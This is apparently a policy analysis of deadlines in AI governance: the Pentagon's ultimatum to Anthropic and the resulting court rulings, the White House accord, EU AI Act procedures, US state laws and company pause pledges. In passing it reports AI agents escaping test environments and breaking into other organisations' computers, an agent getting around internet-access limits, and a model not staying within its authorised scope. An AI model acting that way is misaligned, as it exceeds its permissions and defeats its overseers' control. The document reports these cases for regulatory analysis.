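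The amendment makes it harder to argue that the Pentagon could not accept any contractual limit on surveillance. The Pentagon can reply that OpenAI first accepted the general principle of lawful use and that the amendment restates limits found in existing law. Without the full text of either company's contract, outsiders can't tell how much more Anthropic asked for.

### The demand, part by part

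The demand was clear, and compliance would have been easy to check without inspections, because Anthropic only had to accept the wording by Friday. Compliance with the UN's demands on Iraq and the E3's demands on Iran was much harder to judge.

Each side could describe the other as trying to change the status quo. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place throughout the military's two years of using Claude, but the Pentagon saw a supplier trying to restrict powers that the armed forces already had. Anthropic was not in breach, so it had nothing to cure. It had three days to accept a new term, while even a federal cure notice allows at least ten days to fix a problem.

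The Pentagon did not publicly explain why it chose that Friday. The war with Iran began the next day, so officials may have wanted to settle the matter first, but that is a guess. The short deadline did little to change Anthropic's mind, and it left almost no time to work on the wording the two sides still disagreed about.

The threatened punishment went far beyond losing the contract. Any customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can stop buying. Hegseth also threatened to drive away Anthropic's other customers, using a power that only a government has to settle a disagreement over a purchase.

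The assurance was weakest of all, and Hegseth offered nothing in writing about what would happen if Anthropic agreed. Months later, the government argued in court filings that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic. In the earlier compliance model, that would raise the chance of punishment after compliance and weaken the case for giving in. But the government's lawyers were defending a decision already taken, and Hegseth might well have dropped the threat on 27 February if Anthropic had signed.

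Trump's announcement before the deadline also matters for assurance, because the next company given such a deadline may doubt that it will get the whole period. Anthropic had already refused in public, and even the UN sales convention lets a buyer act early if the seller says it won't perform, but the two sides were still negotiating.

### Threatening to exclude and to compel

Amodei called Hegseth's two threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. The Pentagon's defenders can reasonably answer that if the military depends on a model whose maker restricts its use, it can either remove the restrictions by compelling Anthropic or end the dependence by excluding the company.

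The two threats still undermined each other. Hegseth's talk of forcing Anthropic to supply Claude showed how much the Pentagon needed it, which made the threat to do without it less believable. A defence official had already told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now". At the time, Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems.

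Forcing Anthropic to comply also posed difficulties. The government had used the Defense Production Act during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase supplies of vaccines and ventilators. A senior defence official told Axios that the aim this time would be to make Anthropic adapt its model and remove the safeguards. A defence consultant suggested that Anthropic could challenge this in court by arguing that the Act covers commercially available products, whereas the military's version of Claude was custom-built. Anthropic might also have had to train a new model, which would have required staff who opposed the order to cooperate.

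The government never used the Act against Anthropic, but its threat to do so hurt its own case in court. Judge Lin cited the threat as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

### The designations and the phase-out

Hegseth announced the designation before his department had written down the reasons for it. Michael gave them in a four-page memo on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and wrote that the company's demands and its hostility in the press had turned a manageable negotiation into an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March.

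Talks continued after Hegseth's "final" decision. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording with the message "I think we are very close here," but the talks produced no agreement.

The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The California ruling dates this order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March. Either date puts the removal deadline in early September.

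This order was much narrower than Hegseth's post, which had barred military contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic. In court, the Justice Department conceded that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then many companies had begun reviewing their ties with Anthropic.

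Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and one of the two designations. The second designation fell under a law that sends challenges directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April that court agreed to hear the case quickly but refused to suspend the designation in the meantime, so the removal of Claude went ahead. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

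Meanwhile the military used Claude in the war with Iran. The Pentagon later told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Palantir's Maven targeting system, and the BBC reported this on 5 October. Asked on CNBC in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael said only that it did not use it for "war activities" or "supply chain activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer leaves open whether parts of the Pentagon still use it for other purposes.

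### Two laws and two rulings

Both laws let the defence secretary exclude a technology supplier to reduce a "supply chain risk", but they define that risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
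| What it protects | National security systems | A wider class of government information technology |
| Steps before exclusion | Consult officials, make written findings and notify Congress | Make written findings, and give the supplier notice and a chance to respond unless the matter is urgent |
| Ruling | Struck down in California, 27 August | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit, 25 September |

#### The California ruling

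Judge Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. A company that claims retaliation under the First Amendment must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the action. The government can then win by proving that it would have taken the same action anyway.

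Judge Lin found most of her evidence in the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo gave the company's conduct in the press as a reason for distrust. Nobody in the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. She rejected this argument because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and negotiated over them politely in private.

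The government also asked Judge Lin to apply the more lenient test used when it acts as an employer or a customer. She refused, because cutting off a company's dealings with third parties is an exercise of sovereign power. She added that Anthropic would win under the lenient test too.

She also found a due process violation, because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic without first telling it the reasons. One of those reasons was wrong, and Anthropic could have explained why if it had been asked. Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model that is already running on military systems, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

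Finally, she held that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under section 3252 and that the Pentagon had not followed the procedure the law requires. The law allows exclusion only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the Pentagon did not record considering any. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some agencies won because they had taken no final action. The judge also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

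#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerns only the exclusion under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for the exclusion.

Much of the case depended on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word must mean something malicious because it follows "sabotage" in the text. The majority disagreed, counting Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating how the product works, whatever the motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as accepting that the company acted with "noble intentions".

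The majority noted that Claude had refused some requests from government users and that Anthropic's limits had caused confusion during a military operation. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

This evidence has weaknesses. The refusals in the California record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a model already in military use, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the models and could build restrictions into later versions.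 The Pentagon could refuse to install a new version it disliked, but would then be left with an ageing model.

The majority rejected the First Amendment claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not on its views about AI regulation. Section 4713 normally requires the Pentagon to warn a supplier before excluding it. Hegseth had skipped this step by declaring the matter urgent, even though the removal could take 180 days. The majority held that the law allowed him to exclude Anthropic immediately on these grounds. It rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly given Anthropic its reasons and a fair chance to contest them afterwards.

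#### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read the law too broadly. She argued that Congress wrote it to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and that an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product does not pose that kind of threat. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

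Her objection applies beyond AI, because any supplier that designs a product to refuse certain uses could fall under the majority's definition. The defence secretary could then threaten to exclude that supplier during an ordinary contract negotiation. The law still requires him to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. How much this requirement protects suppliers depends on how closely judges examine his findings, and in this case the majority deferred to the Pentagon.

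#### Can both rulings be right?

Under the statutes, Anthropic could meet one definition but not the other, because an honest company can manipulate its own product without being an adversary.

The First Amendment rulings are harder to reconcile. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues, with some caveats, that refusing to supply a product for certain uses is not speech, even when the company gives principled reasons. The D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar view. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could stop doing business with Anthropic over a contract term, but she found that it had punished the company for making the disagreement public.

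The two courts also examined different actions. Judge Lin ruled on a presidential order covering every agency and on Hegseth's call for a commercial boycott. The other court considered a ban on using Claude in Pentagon work, which is much closer to an ordinary purchasing decision. But the same officials took all these steps within days of each other, so it is odd to attribute one case to retaliation and the other to procurement.

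### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also objected to the lack of notice and pointed to the ruling's conflict with the California ruling.

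The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November. It argued that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast, and full-court rehearings are rare. The request was still pending in late November.

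The exclusion under section 4713 binds contractors on Pentagon work until a court or the Pentagon changes it, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises. The California victory does not help Anthropic on that work.

### What Anthropic gained and lost

Anthropic kept its two exceptions but lost its military business, including the $200 million agreement. The company told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

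That estimate came from a company trying to prove harm, and it assumed that all the measures would stay in force. Judge Lin blocked most of them after less than a month. The evidence of smaller losses is firmer. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

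Anthropic's refusal also won it some public support. Claude's phone app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart the following day. Judge Lin later ruled that the government had treated the company unlawfully.

Investors evidently thought Anthropic could manage without the Pentagon. On 19 November the company listed on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares sold for $83 and closed at $97.17 on the first day. The next morning they were trading at about $87. Around that time Michael repeated on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, but nothing shows that his remarks caused the fall, which may have come before them. Nobody knows what the company would have been worth without the exclusion, so the successful listing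 doesn't show that the exclusion cost it little.

### What the Pentagon gained and lost

The ultimatum failed by the standard Sechser used for military threats, because Anthropic never complied. But the Pentagon got the term it wanted from OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed a contract for classified work before the deadline, so the threat to Anthropic can't explain every such agreement.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling may help the Pentagon more than Anthropic's signature would have. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can threaten to exclude other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs, and those suppliers will know that a court has upheld such an exclusion. Michael said after the ruling that no private company would now "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

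The harm to the Pentagon is harder to measure. It had to replace a model that its officials considered the best available for some military work, and it began doing so as a war started. It also spent months defending measures that went well beyond ending a contract, and a court struck down some of them.

The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using it, according to news reports cited in the California case. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. He may have had good reasons to treat it separately, but a supplier facing a similar deadline could conclude that the government will keep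 dealing with an excluded company if its models are good enough.

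## Which AI laws and pledges already contain dated steps, and what follows if a date is missed?

Several laws and pledges already give AI developers dates to meet, but none imposes an automatic penalty for missing one. In the European Union and New York, public authorities can seek a fine when a developer misses a legal deadline. The six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 face no stated penalty for missing a date, and a developer can usually rewrite a promise it has made only to the public.

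The Pentagon set its deadline for Anthropic during a negotiation, but developers could read most of the terms below before any dispute began.

| Instrument | Demand or promise | Date | Who checks | If the date is missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (2026) | Safety teams, outside auditors, standards and board review | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | The companies' own auditors and boards | No stated penalty |
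| EU AI Act | Answer questions, give access to a model, reduce a risk or withdraw the model | The Commission sets a period in each request for information or access | The Commission's AI Office, sometimes with outside experts | The Commission may impose a fine |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report serious safety incidents | 72 hours after discovery | State officials | The attorney general may seek a fine |
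| Seoul commitments (2024) | Publish a safety framework | The Paris summit of February 2025 | Anyone who looks for the document | No stated penalty |
| Anthropic's safety policy before February 2026 | Pause if safeguards fall behind a model's capabilities | Whenever that happens | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic could amend the policy |
| OpenAI's pause of September 2026 | Resume training only with more safeguards | No date | OpenAI | No stated penalty |

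### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the accord. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical threats, and to ensure that they don't hack into other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, and so would an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board would receive their reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

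Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on the tests. Anyone relying on the results would want to know what counted as passing.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. SpaceX took the place of xAI, which it had absorbed. CNA quotes the White House statement, whose wording varies from step to step.

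| Step | Date | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed" |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 | "will aim" |

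The White House used the words "committed" and "will aim", while "agreed" comes from the news report's summary. The difference matters most for the board review, because a company that promised to aim for January has not broken that promise if its committee first meets in March, unless it never tried to meet the January date.

Even the firmer promises require little by their deadlines. A company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who starts work in the summer. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has set a date for finishing an audit or fully implementing the controls, and that the "critical areas" the controls must cover are undefined. Faisal adds that the companies must also produce roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks by the end of the year.

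The news site Semafor called the accord "nonbinding" but said the December meeting "adds heft" to it, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Both descriptions are fair. In October, Meta had no due date for naming its auditor. Anyone can now ask for the name on 1 January, and a refusal would be awkward.

### What could happen to a company that misses the accord's dates

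The accord contains no penalties, but a company that breaks it might still face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken public promises about privacy as deception. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor would be taking a real legal risk, but a late board meeting would be much harder to present as deception.

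The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four officials leading the task force, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Another is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. Companies may wonder whether a missed date would count against them when they next seek a government contract. The accord doesn't link the two. If officials later did, they would be imposing a penalty on companies that had agreed to the dates but not to that penalty.

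Missed dates could also strengthen the case for a law. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for its work. That period ends around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the accord's last date, so the task force can see who complied before it reports. According to The Western Journal, the accord leaves room for lawmakers to make its steps compulsory later.

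The Trump administration has so far avoided compulsory steps. In June the president signed an order asking developers to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The final order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, so a developer that releases a model without offering it for testing does not miss a deadline.

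The companies have promised to meet regularly and set standards, but Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A company could cite this legal risk as a reason for moving slowly on the standards.

### How the EU AI Act escalates

The EU's AI Act has the most developed sequence of dated steps. It sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and extra duties for providers of the most advanced models because of their "systemic risk". These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

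That year gave providers time to correct their practices, much like a long cure period. The European Commission's AI Office spent the year in informal "technical compliance dialogues" with them. In its guidance, the Commission calls these talks the "first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers when they are not sufficient.

In the Commission's consolidated text of the Act, Article 91 covers requests for information, Article 92 evaluations and Article 93 corrective measures. If the AI Office suspects that a developer has not properly tested whether its model can break out of a sealed test environment, the Commission can request the developer's test records. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline for the reply, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

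If the records are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access to the model, including its source code, by another set deadline. The AI Office can also evaluate a model without first asking for documents if it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of scientific experts.

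If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce that risk. It can also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Commission doesn't have to use these powers in sequence. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand that a developer mitigate a systemic risk, but a restriction or withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would probably still want an evaluation first, because it might have to defend a withdrawal in court.

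Under Article 101, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission may fine a provider at any stage for intentionally or negligently ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a corrective measure. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €500 million or less could owe up to €15 million.

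The word "may" leaves the Commission free not to fine a developer that misses an EU deadline, and the developer pays nothing unless the Commission decides to act. UN sanctions on Iran, by contrast, returned in 2025 because the Security Council did not vote to keep them lifted. The Commission's discretion protects companies from a disproportionate fine for a reply that arrives an hour late, but it also gives them and their governments a reason to lobby the Commission after a missed deadline.

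### Deadlines the Commission sets itself

The four articles set no fixed number of days for any step. The Commission can allow a week for a simple question and much longer for source code, but a developer can't know in advance how much time it will get.

A separate regulation sets out some of the procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it took effect on 10 August 2026 and covers how proceedings open and close, a company's access to the file, and its written comments on preliminary findings. A developer can therefore respond before the Commission fines it, whereas the Pentagon excluded Anthropic without first telling it the reasons. The regulation also applies the EU's standard rules for counting time limits, according to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, so a period of days that would end on a Sunday runs until the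 end of the next working day.

Article 93 also lets an imposed demand become something closer to an agreement. During a "structured dialogue", the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to take specified steps to reduce that risk. The Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. That declaration is an assurance in Schelling's sense, because the provider learns what will end the matter before it commits itself. The Act leaves dates to the parties, and a well-drafted offer would include them.

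Other companies can help start the process. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a business building a general-purpose model into its own product can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. The clinic's supplier could complain if it built its billing software on such a model and could not get the technical documents it was owed. The complaint would not trigger a penalty, but the AI Office could use it as a basis for a request for information.

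### The first binding requests

The Commission used these powers within four weeks of getting them. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, which is too late if Borak is right.

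In some requests, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Those companies had also stayed away from informal talks, so the second set shows the intended sequence, in which the Commission tries voluntary discussions before making binding requests.

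The Commission also wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It asked about incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers. On 6 November it sent both companies more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

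Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This is a serious problem for any deadline that depends on self-reporting, because the time limit may not start running until long after the harm.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that both companies' replies arrived on 24 November. According to Bloomberg, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December, or possibly January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies. It has not announced an evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine over the incidents. The Italian site Punto Informatico ran a headline announcing an investigation after the October requests, but a request for information comes before an investigation.

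### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

The Commission's next step depends on whether the Act applies to agents that escaped during testing, which no court has settled. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers therefore think it does not cover these incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told the site that the rules do not apply to the test itself but start to apply if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

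The text gives the Commission some support. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. But an accidental escape is an odd kind of "real-world testing", and a company could argue that the Article 55 duties begin only once its model is on the market. The Commission might avoid part of this dispute by focusing on risk assessments for models that the companies already sold in Europe.

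A dispute over the scope of the EU's AI Act would also affect reporting deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which generally gives signatories five days to first report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. If the Act does not cover the incident, the five days may never have started. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a formal case could become a trade dispute. A developer that expects the US government to intervene may think a fine is much less likely than it would from reading the Act alone.

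### State laws in the United States

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by refusing to conclude that an incident happened, but it can still benefit from not looking closely for incidents.

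New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties ten times as large. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban. The law now mostly requires developers to publish and report information. For a company with billions in revenue, a $1 million fine would hurt much less than the publicity or customers demanding answers.

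California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish. If they make a major change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company's own promise therefore has some legal force while it lasts, but the company may change it if it explains why.

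Illinois's SB 315 adds safety audits, as Crowell & Moring notes. These audits and those under the White House accord might involve the same work by the same firm, but the Illinois audits are a legal duty. The accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, a gap California has addressed by passing laws to validate AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which has similar requirements for risk management and outside evaluation.

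The Trump administration has tried to limit state laws like these. FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI* describes a December 2025 order that directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify state laws it considered onerous, and tied some federal broadband money to states' conduct. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so New York's dates will stand unless the state changes them, a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. A developer that ignored them in the hope of a federal victory would risk being found in violation of the law.

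### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, around an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Each also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, as a last resort, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep a risk below its threshold.

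METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies in March 2025. Several, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had policies before the Seoul summit, so the deadline can't have prompted all 12 to publish. The companies that published nothing faced no formal consequence.

xAI released a draft on the day the Paris summit opened and said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that date too, and the final policy appeared in August 2025. Campaigners noticed the delay and journalists reported it, but the company kept releasing models in the meantime.

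The promise to publish had a date that outsiders could check, but other Seoul promises were harder to judge. In 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitment to transparency because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing detailed safety information. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline, before or after a release, for publishing this information, so neither side could prove its case from the dates.

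### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had no calendar deadline. It applied when a model reached a dangerous capability, such as the ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If Anthropic did not yet have the matching safeguards, it would pause training or delay deployment until it did.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic no longer promised to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of safety goals. It would grade itself on these goals but did not treat them as hard commitments. The new policy appeared on the day Hegseth met Amodei, but it concerned dangerous capabilities and left Anthropic's two exceptions for military use in place.

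Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones stopped. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were moving ahead quickly. Anthropic also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements alone.

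Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told *Time* that the change showed how far methods for assessing risk had fallen behind the technology. He welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Anthropic's reasoning about competition is hard to dismiss, but the company could have made the same argument in 2023. The pledge was valuable because it let employees, customers and governments know what Anthropic would do when stopping would hurt the company. A promise that applies only when Anthropic is well ahead covers the case where pausing would hurt it least. Leading developers have often been close to one another, so the promise may seldom apply.

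The change also shows how little a company's own policy can bind it. Anthropic's board could approve amendments, and nobody outside the company had a contractual right to object. California's SB 53 would have required Anthropic to explain a major change, which Anthropic did anyway. If the pledge had been a term in a customer contract, Anthropic would have needed that customer's consent to remove it.

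### OpenAI pauses without a date for resuming

OpenAI paused some of its work several times in 2026, although no known law or contract required it to. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety policy. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

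A broader pause followed in late September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI said it would pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and would also pause running them with tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI must be confident it has additional safeguards in place before it resumes. A few days later, news reports said the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

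OpenAI's test is a relaxation condition, but it lacks most of what would make it useful to anyone else. OpenAI did not publicly specify the safeguards, name an outsider to confirm them, or set a date for reporting on progress. The test requires only that OpenAI be confident, so the company could resume, without breaking its word, as soon as its leaders changed their minds.

There are reasons to leave such a test open. In September, OpenAI may not have known which safeguards would work, and a fixed date could have pushed it to resume before they were ready. It could have avoided this by promising a public progress report every two weeks and an outside check before restarting, without setting a restart date.

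It is unclear whether the September pause has ended. OpenAI's 2 December deal to supply the GPT-6 family to SpaceX's Grok Build does not settle the question, because a company can sell models it has already trained while the training of newer ones remains paused.

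## How is leverage kept or lost while the clock runs?

A party that sets a deadline can lose leverage before the date arrives. A customer facing a cut-off can find another supplier, after which the cut-off would do it little harm. If a government keeps postponing its own deadline, people may stop expecting it to act. The United States postponed enforcing its deadline for the sale of TikTok five times. It got a sale a year late, on terms that critics consider softer than the law required. For frontier AI, customers switching models is probably the bigger problem, because models that anyone can download have been catching up with the best commercial ones in roughly four to seven months.

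### Extensions and the sale of TikTok

In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, 270 days to give up control of the app in the United States. After that, the law barred American app stores from offering TikTok and hosting companies from running it. The law, which Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals* reproduces in its notes, sets fines of up to $5,000 for each user who reaches the app through a violation. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the fines could in theory have reached $850 billion. The app stores and hosts would have paid them, so the threat did not depend on collecting money from a company in China.

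The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. He first had to certify to Congress that there was a path to a sale, that the parties had made significant progress, and that binding agreements were in place to complete the sale in the extra time.

TikTok and some of its users challenged the law, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. The ban took effect on 19 January. President Trump took office the next day and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it. He repeated this order four times, according to the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*.

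| Order signed | No enforcement until | Length of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 | 75 days |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 | 75 days |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 | 90 days |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 90 days |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 | 120 days from signing |

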